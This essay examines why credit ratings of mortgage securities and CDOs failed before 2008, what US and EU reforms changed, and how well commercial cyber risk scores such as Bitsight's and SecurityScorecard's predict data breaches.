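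S&P seems to have carried the figure over from corporate debt, where its analysts had chosen it partly to match the results of an older procedure. It looked cautious when S&P adopted it in 2001. An estimate for 1995 to 2002 put the correlation between losses on different mortgage pools at only 0.06, and subprime securities then made up just 30 to 40 per cent of a typical pool in this kind of CDO. By 2004 they commonly made up three-quarters or more, which made the pools much more uniform and the assumption decisive.

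The agencies also counted the benefit of diversification twice. They penalised mortgage pools that were concentrated in one region, so lenders spread their loans across the country, which made each mortgage security safer. The main risk left was a nationwide fall in house prices. A CDO could not reduce that risk by holding a hundred such securities, but the agencies still gave it credit for diversification when they rated it.

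Around 2006, a few CDO specialists at one agency tried modelling the mortgages behind the securities and found a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote up the result because they knew their method was crude and other colleagues were responsible for rating these products.

MacKenzie takes this as evidence that the agencies' internal organisation mattered as well as their fees. One group rated mortgage securities and another rated CDOs, and the CDO group took its colleagues' grades as inputs. When banks built CDOs out of corporate CDOs, a single group rated both levels. That group examined the underlying companies and gave less generous ratings, and the market stayed small. The agencies earned fees from both products, so fees alone cannot explain why they examined one more carefully than the other. Fees may still help explain why nobody at the agencies pursued a finding that would have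 closed a very profitable market.

### How banks designed securities to the grade

The three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. The chairman of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations attributed most of the increase to complex financial products. A handful of large firms issued most of these products, and *Race to the Top* (Wang and Xu, 2015) argues that this concentration shifted bargaining power from the agencies to the issuers. A bank that arranges many CDOs a year can take far more business elsewhere than an ordinary company that sells a bond every few years.

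*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how a CDO obtained its grades. The offering document usually made the sale conditional on particular grades from particular agencies. The bank sent its proposed structure to an agency, and the two might then discuss and revise the assumptions. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. The bank often had a good idea of the grade before it asked, because the agencies gave banks free access to their rating software. A bank could adjust the tranche sizes until the software returned the grade the bank wanted.

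Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a defence of the issuer-pays model, regards published methods as one of the main safeguards against bias, because outsiders can check whether an agency follows them. But issuers can also use a published method to find out which risks the rater ignores. The CDO models inferred a bond's risk of default largely from its grade and type, so a bank could choose the bonds that paid the most interest for their grade. Chris Ricciardi, then a banker at Prudential Securities, noticed in the late 1990s that some mortgage tranches paid more than corporate debt with the same rating, and his team built a CDO to exploit the difference. High interest usually reflects risk, so banks that choose bonds this way tend to collect risks the grade has missed. An AI developer that can run a rater's published test as often as it likes before release has a similar advantage.

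Banks could also shop for ratings. Ichimura (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, summarises research by Benmelech and Dlugosz on CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debt. Tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were more severe. One would expect this pattern if banks had asked several agencies for ratings and published only the most generous one.

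Mandel replies that most investors insist on more than one rating and distrust bonds that have only one. A second rating is less reassuring if the second agency adjusts its rating to match its competitor's. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, even though investors had paid extra for the second rating. When a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, an agency was more likely to raise its rating above what its model supported. The two agencies often disagreed about correlation, and even about the quality of the assets, yet their AAA tranches were usually the same size.

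Wang and Xu's mathematical model shows how competition can produce this result. An issuer pays every agency a small fee, λ, for a provisional rating, and pays a further fee, χ, only to the agency whose rating it publishes, which is always the highest. The winning agency's profit is

λ + χ − c − |a − x|

where c is the cost of investigating, a is the rating and x is the bond's true value. The last term represents damage to the agency's reputation, which grows with the size of the error. Raising a improves the chance of winning χ but is likely to cost more reputation. A single agency has no competitor to beat, so it reports its honest estimate. With several agencies the ratings are inflated, and the inflation increases with the number of agencies and with the size of χ.

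If the model lets agencies publish unsolicited ratings, an issuer cannot hide a low one, and adding agencies reduces rating inflation instead of increasing it. If a third party pays, every agency reports honestly. These results assume that a wrong rating always damages the agency's reputation in proportion to the error. In reality, the damage may come years later or fall on all the agencies together.

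### Adjustments outside the model

Griffin and Tang obtained data on 916 CDOs from one of the three major agencies and compared the share of each deal that the agency's own credit model would allow to be AAA with the share actually rated AAA. The actual share was larger by an average of 12.1 per cent of the deal, and 84 per cent of the adjustments to the model's result were upward.

The adjustments were largest where the model's results were least favourable. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6 per cent, but the agency granted 69.4 per cent. In the fifth with the highest results, the adjustment was close to zero. Analysts may have good reasons to depart from a model, such as an experienced manager or an insurance policy that covers some losses, but these did not explain the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments were also later downgraded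 more severely, which suggests that the analysts were not adding useful knowledge.

The agency had also relaxed its standard for AAA. It published a maximum default probability for each grade, but only 1.4 per cent of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met the AAA limit. More than nine in ten met only the AA limit. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB if the agency had followed both its model and its published standard. A foundation, a business school and a university supported the research. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012 also includes the main results.

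The study does not show why the analysts made these adjustments. The evidence is consistent with a wish to please clients, particularly given the later finding about competitors, but also with a habit of giving every CDO roughly the same structure. Following the model strictly would not have made the ratings reliable either. Its results were more accurate than the final grades, but the agencies' models assumed that mortgage securities were unlikely to fail together.

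### Expected and observed defaults

Mandel's defence of the agencies contains some of the clearest evidence of how badly the ratings performed. Using figures the agencies reported to the SEC, it shows how many of the securities that Moody's and S&P had graded by 2006 defaulted by 2016. The table below compares these figures with Moody's estimates from the early 1990s, quoted by MacKenzie, of how many companies with a given grade would default within ten years.

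| Grade in 2006 | Mortgage-backed securities in default by 2016 | CDOs in default by 2016 | Earlier ten-year estimate for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime (AAA) | 22 per cent | 19 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| High grade | 46 per cent | 26 per cent | not given |
| Medium grade | 68 per cent | 40 per cent | 4.4 per cent (for BBB) |
| Below investment grade | 82 per cent | 44 per cent | not given |

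Mandel points out that better grades defaulted less often in both markets, "just as they should be". But AAA mortgage securities defaulted 22 times as often as the earlier estimate for AAA companies, and medium-grade ones at least 15 times as often as the estimate for BBB companies. The agencies' own standards for CDOs were even stricter than those estimates, and Griffin and Tang report that Fitch allowed an AAA tranche a 0.08 per cent chance of default over seven years. Mandel's figures do not include Fitch's CDOs, but no reasonable allowance for different agencies or three extra years would raise 0.08 per cent to anything near 19 per cent.

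The ratings' ordering of securities was also less useful than it first appears. The lowest-rated mortgage securities defaulted 3.7 times as often as the highest-rated, and the lowest-rated CDOs only 2.3 times as often. Medium-grade CDOs did barely better than those below investment grade, even though many investors' rules allowed them to buy only the medium-grade ones.

Mandel argues that nobody can forecast the economy, so agencies can reasonably be expected only to rank risks within one sector. By that standard, the 2006 ratings did quite well. But investors used them to compare sectors. MacKenzie explains that ratings let buyers compare a CDO with a familiar corporate bond by the interest each paid at the same grade. Anyone who chose an AAA mortgage security over a BBB corporate bond for safety probably chose the riskier investment, unless BBB companies did several times worse after 2006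 than in the past. The ranking failed for that comparison because ratings within one sector were badly calibrated.

An AAA grade meant, in part, that a bond could survive an unforeseeable disaster, so such a disaster is not much of an excuse for the grade. Mandel cites S&P's description of an AAA bond as one that could withstand a slump like the Great Depression. According to MacKenzie, defaults on American mortgages approached the level the agencies used to test for such a slump but did not clearly exceed it.

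These figures count securities rather than money, and an AAA bond that defaults may still repay most of what it owes. The defaults also took years to emerge. When MacKenzie wrote in 2011, the agencies had downgraded many AAA tranches of subprime securities, but only a few had defaulted. CDOs failed faster. By then, about 30 per cent of the CDOs of this kind issued in 2005 had suffered a formal event of default, as had over 40 per cent of those from the first half of 2006 and over 70 per cent of those from the second half. Anyone who checked only the AAA mortgage tranches after three or four years would have judged the ratings much more favourably than Mandel's figures for 2016 justify.

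Mandel is chief economic strategist at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute published the report in 2020, while the SEC was reviewing how rating agencies are paid. The report lists no sponsor.

### What Congress changed

Before the 2008 crisis, regulators relied heavily on rating agencies to regulate themselves. *A hard nut to crack*, by Mennillo and Sinclair, describes how governments abandoned that approach afterwards. In the United States, the main change was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tried to make ratings easier to check, make agencies easier to sue and make the law less dependent on their ratings.

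The Act required the SEC to make each agency disclose more about its methods and the past performance of its ratings. Agencies registered with the SEC now publish how many securities at each grade defaulted over one, three and ten years. This disclosure lets outsiders test the ratings' calibration, though it doesn't make a rating correct. Mandel could compile the default figures above only because the agencies had to report them. The SEC also examines the agencies annually and can revoke a registration.

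The Act also made it easier for investors to sue. They can bring a claim if the facts they present strongly suggest that an agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. Congress also repealed an exemption that had protected agencies when issuers quoted their ratings in the formal documents for a public sale. After the repeal, an agency that consented to the quotation could be liable as an expert, much as an auditor is.

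The agencies responded by refusing consent. SEC rules required those documents to include ratings for many asset-backed securities, so issuers could neither include the ratings nor omit them, and public sales stalled. Within days, the SEC's staff said it would not recommend action against issuers that omitted the ratings, and it later extended this policy indefinitely. The toughest liability provision therefore had little effect in the market where ratings had failed worst. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) concludes that regulators thwarted Congress's intent "at every turn" and that the reforms failed.

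The third part of the Act required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and use other measures of credit risk. This addressed McGuire's complaint that rating agencies were selling regulatory licences. MacKenzie cites a 2007 count of more than 100 federal laws and 50 regulations that referred to ratings. But many private investors had similar rules in their contracts, which a change in federal rules does not alter. In the same survey, 74 per cent of American fund managers and 78 per cent of European ones could not buy bonds below a minimum grade. The government also still used ratings in 2020, when the Federal Reserve relied on them to decide which companies' bonds it could buy during the pandemic.

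### The proposal to assign raters

None of these measures changed who chooses and pays the agency. An amendment by Senator Al Franken would have changed this for structured products such as mortgage securities and CDOs. A board overseen by the SEC would have assigned an agency to produce the first rating of each new product, so that a bank could no longer reward a lenient agency with its next deal. The Senate passed the amendment 64 to 35 in May 2010.

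The final Act instead required the SEC to study the idea. After the study, the SEC was to set up an assignment system unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better. It published the study in December 2012, held a public discussion in May 2013 and never adopted a system. An SEC advisory committee again considered other ways to pay agencies in 2019 and 2020, but the basic model did not change.

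Opponents had arguments against assigning agencies at random, as well as an interest in preventing it. Mandel writes that an agency chosen at random for a fixed fee would gain nothing from doing better work. Lucas raises the same concern. A government body would also have to decide which agencies were good enough to join the list. Judging them by defaults would require waiting for a full economic cycle, while judging them by staff numbers and published methods could admit poor raters. Mandel also fears that agencies would hesitate to downgrade government debt if a government body controlled their work.

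In an earlier piece on Franken's plan, the Progressive Policy Institute accepted that the aim was to stop issuers from shopping for the highest grade, but it expected new competition and better public information to push firms such as S&P to improve. Becker and Milbourn's results give little support to the idea that competition would have this effect.

The objection about effort is serious, and Wang and Xu's model does not resolve it. They show that agencies paid by a third party would report their findings honestly, but not that they would look hard enough. A board could give more work to agencies with better records, but it might take a decade to learn which agencies had rated AAA bonds well. It could judge low grades sooner because those bonds default more often. No country has tried the system on a large scale, so there is no evidence on whether the gain in honesty would outweigh a loss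 of effort.

The SEC made unsolicited ratings of structured products easier. Since 2010, a bank that hires an agency to rate such a product has had to give other registered agencies access to the information it supplies. In Wang and Xu's model, this is the condition under which competition improves ratings. But the rule gives agencies only the information and no income for using it, whereas in the model every agency that rates a bond receives at least a small fee.

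### Registration and rotation in Europe

The European Union had almost no specific rules for credit rating agencies before the crisis. A 2009 regulation required them to register and banned them from advising the companies they rate, including on the design of structured products. ESMA took over supervision of the agencies in 2011 and publishes data on how their ratings have performed. The SEC similarly banned agencies from rating products they helped design. A bank can still use an agency's published criteria to work out which tranche to shrink, even though these bans stop the agency's analysts from telling it.

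Amendments in 2013 introduced a rotation rule, under which issuers of re-securitisations must generally change agencies after four years. Re-securitisations are securities built from other securities, as the mortgage CDOs were. The European Commission had proposed much wider rotation, but the final law limited it to this product. Investors had largely stopped buying re-securitisations by then, so the rule has rarely applied and provides almost no evidence about how rotation affects accuracy.

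Rotating agencies might not have prevented the earlier failures. Rotation works best where a rater has grown close to a long-standing client or fears losing that client, but the issuer still chooses the next agency and can choose a lenient one. Before 2008, banks could already change agencies from one deal to the next, and this freedom put pressure on the agencies.

The 2013 amendments also require an issuer that wants a rating for a structured product to hire at least two agencies. This guards against the selective use of a single rating, which Benmelech and Dlugosz identified as a problem. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang's results suggest that two ratings may not be enough. In their data, AAA tranches rated by both large agencies had a worse record than those rated by only one of them.

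### The legal settlements

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued S&P over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, and Moody's reached a similar settlement in January 2017 for nearly $864 million. Mandel says that the S&P case focused on a few incidents in which staff did not follow procedures, and that neither case produced enough evidence for a finding of fraud. Both cases settled, so no court ruled on that evidence. In the announcement Mandel cites, the Justice Department described S&P's payment as a settlement for "defrauding investors". S&P did not admit to breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts acknowledging that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating models.

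### More caution, with little sign of better accuracy

Legal penalties can make a rating agency more careful, but they can also just make it harsher. Investors sue when a highly rated bond defaults, but rarely when a low-rated bond repays in full. An agency that fears lawsuits can therefore protect itself by lowering its ratings, even if it has learned nothing new about the companies.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the Act passed, agencies gave lower ratings to comparable corporate bonds and issued more false warnings, meaning speculative grades for companies that did not default within the following year. Bond and stock prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them. The paper found no evidence that the Act had made ratings more accurate.

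Their measure of false warnings should be read with care because even a correctly graded speculative company will usually survive the year. An increase in false warnings is better evidence, but a recovering economy would also produce one, and the Act passed as the United States was coming out of recession. Dimitrov and colleagues tested for the effect of the business cycle and still found the change. It was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. The researchers interpret this as a defensive reaction, because Moody's and S&P have the most reputation to protect in those industries. However, the Act applied to the whole country at once, so there was no unaffected group of American ratings for comparison.

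*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that agencies were still doing favours for clients, which suggests that they had not become uniformly stricter. The paper examined loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, a market of about $900 billion. Walt Disney, for example, arranged a $2.25 billion loan facility of this kind in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have added up to about $225,000 a year in interest. An agency that cares only about credit risk should ignore that difference.

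Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost the borrower more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade each quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, or 26 per cent of the average. When agencies did downgrade, they took longer if the cost was high. The effect was strongest where the agency's own rating determined the interest rate and where the borrower was likely to be a more profitable client.

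Borrowers choose these contracts, and a company confident about its future might accept a steep penalty for a downgrade because it does not expect one. Herpfer and Maturana therefore compared the same loan at times when the next downgrade would have cost the borrower more with times when it would have cost less. The pattern also held when they excluded the first two years of each loan, after which any private grounds for optimism should have become public or proved wrong. It held during a collapse in commodity prices, when companies that depended on commodities could hardly have hidden their problems from the rating agencies. Borrowers facing costly downgrades did not later perform better than others, and a standard financial measure showed they were closer to default than other borrowers with the same rating.

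The agencies' behaviour changed little from 2001 to 2016, and Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the link between cost and downgrades weakened after the settlements. Moody's settled only in January 2017, so this record is better evidence of the effects of the crisis, Dodd-Frank and the threat of lawsuits than of the settlements. The result is compatible with that of Dimitrov and colleagues, because an agency can lower its ratings overall and still be more lenient with the clients that have most to lose.

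The banks that made the loans appear to have allowed for the agencies' conflict of interest. They charged a spread over the benchmark rate that was about 6 per cent larger when the average cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They were also more likely to sell such loans, and they sold them faster. A year after a loan was made, much of the extra spread had disappeared from its market price, so the mutual funds and other investors who bought it later received less compensation for relying on a biased rating.

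## Cyber risk scores and the prediction of breaches

Cyber risk scores are harder to check against outcomes than credit ratings. Defaults are publicly recorded, but an organisation that suffers a data breach (unauthorised access to its private data) may keep quiet about it or never find out. The best-known raters, Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, have published studies in which organisations with poor scores suffered breaches several times as often as those with good scores.

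Many users of these scores want to assess another organisation's security. In 2013 attackers stole the card details of more than 40 million customers of the American retailer Target, using network credentials stolen from a small supplier of heating and ventilation systems. Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, use the case to explain why companies now want to assess their suppliers. Insurers use the scores to choose customers and set prices. Raters typically collect their data without the rated organisation's knowledge, as JD Supra notes, so most cyber scores are unsolicited ratings.

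### How raters score an organisation from outside

A rater first has to work out which internet addresses, the numbers machines use to reach each other, belong to the organisation. A large company may have many. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) describes how Bitsight did this in 2015, when Jacobs worked there. A researcher identified the organisation's main website, number of employees and subsidiaries, then searched routing records and regional registries for addresses allocated to the organisation or its subsidiaries. A second researcher checked the result. By then Bitsight had mapped 1.8 billion addresses, 42 per cent of all those in the older but still common IPv4 format, and could observe 36,982 organisations.

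Scanning software then checks those addresses for weaknesses. It contacts each one and records which services respond, whether a database accepts connections from strangers, and whether the encryption software is out of date. Some signs come from traffic that the organisation's own machines send. Infected computers, which criminals often control in groups called botnets, regularly contact web domains for instructions. A security company that works out which domains they will contact can register some of those domains and log the addresses that connect.

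The rater then has to turn thousands of observations into one number. Sohval (2024), in *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores*, explains how SecurityScorecard does this with more than 200 types of measurement. A large network will have more faults than a small one even if its owner is equally careful, so SecurityScorecard compares each organisation with others of about the same size on the internet. For each type of fault it calculates

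z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the number of faults found, μ is the average for organisations of that size and σ is the standard deviation. If organisations of a certain size expose four remote-login services on average, with a standard deviation of three, one that exposes ten has a z-score of 2. SecurityScorecard multiplies each z-score by a weight, adds the results and rescales the total to a score between 0 and 100, with a grade from A to F. Faults that correlated more strongly with past breaches get larger weights. Bitsight's scale runs from 250 to 900, and a higher number means better security.

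Many of the faults that count against an organisation could hardly cause a breach by themselves. Edwards and colleagues argue that an expired security certificate and an infected computer probably both result from poor network management. Krebs on Security (2018) describes, for example, how intruders took data on 148 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax over 76 days, unnoticed because an expired certificate had disabled a traffic inspection tool. The following year, Equifax also let the certificate on one of its public websites expire, which an outside scan would have caught, though it might well have missed the earlier lapse.

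Mike Lloyd of RedSeal, a company whose own software models networks from the inside, compared outside scoring to judging a building's fire risk from a photograph taken across the street. The comparison is fair, but an insurer with photographs of 30,000 buildings and a list of those that later burned could still learn something about fire risk. Validity studies are needed to determine whether cyber raters have learned enough from outside data to predict breaches.

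### The raters' own studies

*From the Server Room to the Board Room* (Fagan) reports Bitsight's most widely quoted result, that companies rated 400 or below were more than five times as likely to have had a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or above. The data covered 27,458 companies in 22 industries over two years and included 2,671 breaches from a database supplied by the insurance consultancy Advisen.

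Bitsight carried out this comparison itself and mentions no adjustment for company size in its public summaries. A large company has more machines to misconfigure, more data worth stealing and more journalists watching it, so size alone could produce both a lower rating and more reported breaches. It is also unclear from the summaries whether Bitsight used ratings from before or after the breaches. Its rating takes past breaches into account, so if it used later ratings, part of the fivefold difference exists because the breaches lowered the ratings.

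Bitsight also lists a study by Verisk, which supplies data to insurers, that found a breach probability of less than 1 per cent for organisations rated 700 or above and nearly 3 per cent for those rated below 500. These figures are more informative than a ratio, because they show that about 97 of every 100 organisations in the low-rated group had no recorded breach. Bitsight's *Should Security Ratings Require Independent Verification?* cites an IHS Markit study in which low-rated companies were four times as likely to suffer a breach as higher-rated ones. The same article states that security ratings are "not designed to be predictive" but indicate the likelihood of a negative event, although a likelihood of future harm is a prediction and the raters advertise it as one.

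Edwards and colleagues used Bitsight's data from 2015 to test how individual weaknesses, rather than the overall rating, related to botnet infection. File sharing through BitTorrent had by far the strongest relationship with infections per employee, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Encryption errors and risky open services had correlations of 0.14 to 0.18. Organisations with any infection had slightly fewer encryption errors than those with none.

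The strong result for file sharing may be flawed because the researchers divided both file sharing and infections by the same estimate of employee numbers, so an estimate that is too low makes both look high. They considered this problem and found that the relationship held in every industry. That makes the problem less worrying, although estimates can be wrong within an industry too. They say they found correlations and make no causal claim.

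Campanelli's *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings' Correlation to Likelihood of Breach*, on Bitsight's website, presents the paper as proof of this correlation, which the paper did not test. Botnet infections are one of the inputs to Bitsight's rating, so the paper mainly shows that some of the rating's inputs correlate with another input.

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's security data on 365,000 organisations with malicious attacks that had led to an insurance notice or claim between 2018 and 2021. These records are a better measure of outcomes than publicly reported breaches because they include attacks that the public never hears about. Bitsight had no access to the incident records, so it could not tune its rating to them. According to Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*, the overall rating and 13 narrower measures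 correlated with incidents, and the speed at which organisations fix known vulnerabilities had the strongest correlation.

However, the published report gives no effect sizes and refers readers to a separate analysis for the statistics. With enough organisations, even a very small difference in risk will be statistically significant, so an insurer cannot tell from significance alone how much to change a price. The report also advises organisations to improve on these measures to lower their risk, but a correlation cannot justify that advice. If slow patching and breaches both result from an understaffed security team, better patching may help only a little.

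SecurityScorecard's headline figure is higher than any of Bitsight's. Sohval collected 16,583 publicly reported breaches from 2019 to mid-2023 and an equal number of organisations without one, matched by the size of their internet presence. Sohval left out stolen laptops and accidental disclosures, which an outside scan could hardly be expected to predict. After SecurityScorecard reset its weights using these data, organisations graded F were 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those graded A. Because of the matching, the size of an organisation's internet presence does not explain this difference.

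But SecurityScorecard tuned the weights on breaches from the same period that it used to calculate the 13.8. Tuning fits a formula partly to chance patterns in the data, so the formula fits old breaches better than new ones. Sohval does not describe setting any breaches aside for a final test. Because the formula has about 200 weights and the data cover more than 33,000 organisations, the ratio would probably not fall drastically on new data, but the study does not show how far it would fall. The claim that the new formula improved the ratio by 79 per cent is weaker still, because the old formula was not tuned on those breaches.

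Companies report only approximate dates for breaches, so Sohval estimated each date and averaged the measurements of the organisation from four weeks before it to four weeks after. Some of the measurements may therefore have been taken after attackers had entered the network.

### Tests by academic researchers

*The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) compared 257 American hospitals that had reported a breach between 2014 and 2019 with 331 similar hospitals that had not. The study used Bitsight ratings from before each breach and controlled for lasting differences between hospitals, such as size and ownership. Each additional rating point was associated with 0.6 per cent lower odds of a breach, or about 45 per cent lower odds for 100 points.

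This paper is better evidence than Bitsight's own study that the ratings rank organisations by risk, but its estimates of absolute risk are unusable. It gives a hospital rated 400 a 38 per cent chance of a breach in a year, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 74 per cent, and the range of probabilities in its abstract differs from the one in its results section. The researchers also deliberately oversampled hospitals that had suffered a breach. They counted 23 to 48 breaches a year from 2014 to 2018 among about 4,800 hospitals, so the true base rate was 1 per cent or less. Burton promoted the result on Bitsight's website in *Independent Study Finds Hospitals With Low Bitsight Ratings Have Greater Breach Risk*. The researchers worked at universities, but Bitsight supplied the ratings.

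In *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022) measure how much a score adds to what an insurer already knows, which the studies above do not. The researchers trained each model on 70 per cent of 38,345 companies in health care, retail, and oil and gas, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

They measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen company that suffered a breach than to a randomly chosen company that did not. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. A model using only each company's sector and number of employees scored 76.5 per cent. Adding Bitsight's ratings raised this to 77.8 per cent, and adding information about the companies' suppliers raised it to 78.8 per cent.

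The ratings therefore put about 13 more pairs in every 1,000 in the right order. The improvement was small but statistically significant, so the ratings contain information that size and sector lack. It did not appear among the companies the models ranked as most at risk, where a buyer or insurer would most want help.

American health care providers must report large breaches by law, so sector partly predicts which breaches become public. This may make the simple model look more accurate than it is. The companies in the test set also came from the same sectors and years as those in the training set, which makes the test easier than predicting future breaches. Hu and colleagues, one of whom received funding from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thank Bitsight's staff for data and feedback.

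In *Scoring the Unscorables*, Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) used no commercial scores. Their software visited organisations' websites and recorded which technologies each site used, and a model learned which combinations were associated with reported incidents. Sarabi and Liu work at the University of Michigan, and Karir works at a risk analytics company. The table below shows the model's AUC for two databases of incidents from 2022 and 2023, using only organisations that were not in its training data.

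| Information given to the model | General cyber incidents | Ransomware attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sector only | 90.7 per cent | 80.6 per cent |
| Website technologies only | 92.3 per cent | 86.7 per cent |
| Both | 94.9 per cent | 89.5 per cent |

The results look much better than those of Hu and colleagues, largely because the task was easier. The victims came from incident reports and the comparison group from a random selection of popular websites. A model can do well on such data by recognising the kind of organisation that appears in incident reports. Schools and colleges were so common in the general database that sector alone was nearly enough to separate victims from the comparison group.

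Sarabi and colleagues also collected most of their website data after the incidents, so they avoid calling their results forecasts. When they used archived pages from before each incident, accuracy fell, which they attribute to gaps in the archive. Accuracy also fell, to 79.3 per cent for ransomware and 84.9 per cent for general incidents, when they trained a model on one database and tested it on the other. A score that predicts one kind of attack well may be noticeably worse at predicting another. However, models trained on ransomware attacks from 2022 and 2023 did just as well on attacks from the first seven months of 2024.

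### What a fivefold difference means for 10,000 firms

Taken together, the studies make it likely that cyber scores rank organisations better than chance. Even a large difference in risk, however, says little about any one firm when breaches are rare. Suppose that a rater scores 10,000 firms, of which 200 suffer a breach within a year, and that the 1,000 with the worst scores suffer breaches at five times the rate of the rest. If r is the rate among the other 9,000, then

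9,000 × r + 1,000 × 5r = 200

which makes r about 1.4 per cent, and the rate in the worst-scored group about 7.1 per cent.

| Group | Firms | Firms with a breach | Firms without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-scored | 1,000 | 71 | 929 |
| All others | 9,000 | 129 | 8,871 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |

An insurer could use this score to set premiums. If every breach costs $1 million, the average firm should pay $20,000 a year before the insurer's own costs and profit. The worst-scored firms should pay about $71,000 and the others about $14,000. An insurer that charged everybody $20,000 would lose lower-risk firms to a rival that used the score, and keep the higher-risk ones. It would not matter that 929 of the 1,000 worst-scored firms made no claim, because premiums from the whole group would cover the 71 that did. Bitsight says that insurers that collect more than half of the world's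 cyber insurance premiums use its data.

A company with many suppliers also has a portfolio. If breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 suppliers suffers a breach within the year is 25 per cent when all 20 are from the better group and 77 per cent when they are from the worst-scored group.

The score is a poor basis for judging a single firm. A buyer that rejected every supplier in the worst-scored group would turn away 13 firms that have no breach that year for each one that does. The buyer would still need to be careful about the other suppliers, because 129 of the 200 breaches (64 per cent) happen to firms outside that group. It is reasonable to ask a supplier with a bad score more questions, which costs much less than rejecting it.

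The example probably makes real scores look more predictive than they are. It compares the worst-scored firms with all the others, while Bitsight's fivefold difference is between companies at the two ends of its scale. The calculation for insurers also assumes that breaches happen independently. Hu and colleagues found that some technology suppliers serve almost every retailer in their data, so one successful attack on such a supplier could lead to claims from many well-scored firms at once. Credit rating agencies underestimated the same danger in mortgage securities. An insurer with well-calibrated scores for each customer would still need to know which suppliers its customers share.

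### Problems with the underlying data

Every study of public breaches depends on who reports them. Hu and colleagues found that the share of companies with a breach rose from 1.00 per cent in the first year of their data to 1.55 per cent in the last, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from better reporting. A careless company may be less likely to discover a breach, which would make a low score look less justified than it is. A famous company is more likely to have its breaches exposed, which could bias the result in either direction. Records of AI incidents have similar gaps. Marsh McLennan's claims data avoid some of these problems, since an insured company has a financial reason to report an attack, but they cover only the broker's clients.

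Past attacks also change how organisations behave. A company that has just suffered a breach often spends heavily on security, so a simple comparison can wrongly suggest that better security leads to more breaches. Woods and Böhme's *SoK*, a review of attempts to measure cyber risk, shows how simple statistical relationships of this kind produce spurious results.

Raters also attribute IP addresses to the wrong organisation. Sarabi and colleagues explain that there is no complete global directory of who uses which address. Registries often list the internet provider but not its smaller customers, larger companies need not keep their entries up to date, and cloud companies keep moving addresses between clients. Millions of small firms have no addresses of their own, so they cannot get a meaningful score from this method.

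Wrongly assigned addresses usually add noise, which makes a score look less accurate than it could be. In a study like that of Edwards and colleagues, these errors can make a score look more accurate. They used the same address map to measure both weaknesses and infections, so if the map wrongly assigned a block of home internet connections to a company, the study would attribute both the file sharing and the infections on those connections to the company.

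Nearly all the research on commercial scores also depends on data from the company whose product is under test. Bitsight supplied the ratings for the hospital study, the supply chain study and the Marsh McLennan study. It can decide which researchers get data, and it has no reason to advertise a disappointing result. Researchers who receive old ratings also need to know whether customers saw those ratings at the time or the rater recalculated them later with an improved formula. Hu and colleagues reported only a small gain, which shows that a vendor's help does not guarantee a favorable result.

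Another approach is to compare raters with each other. Keskin and colleagues asked ten raters to score their own university, the University at Albany, and four agreed to do so for free. FICO gave it 482 out of 850, Bitsight between 540 and 570 out of 900, RiskRecon 6.8 out of 10 and ComplyScore 80 out of 100. The scores ranged from 57 to 80 per cent of the maximum.

These percentages understate the disagreement among FICO, Bitsight and RiskRecon, because their scales do not start at zero. Measured from the bottom of each scale, the university was 33 per cent of the way up FICO's, 45 to 49 per cent up Bitsight's and 64 per cent up RiskRecon's. The three agreed more closely about its relative position. FICO called it high risk, Bitsight put it in the bottom 30 per cent of educational institutions and RiskRecon in the bottom 20 per cent. ComplyScore's higher mark was provisional, since its full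 assessment relies on a questionnaire that the organisation fills in.

One university's case cannot show how often raters disagree. But CyberCompare, which advises buyers of security products, also found significant differences when it asked several raters to scan the same test domain. If raters find different faults at the same addresses, at least some of their disagreement comes from the scans and not from how they weight the faults.

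### Who pays the cyber raters

All four raters in the Albany test sell subscriptions. Their business model resembles the one Moody's and S&P abandoned in the 1970s, but the organisations they score can also subscribe. Bitsight markets its ratings to companies that want to compare their security with their competitors'. SecurityScorecard also sells digital forensics and help in responding to attacks.

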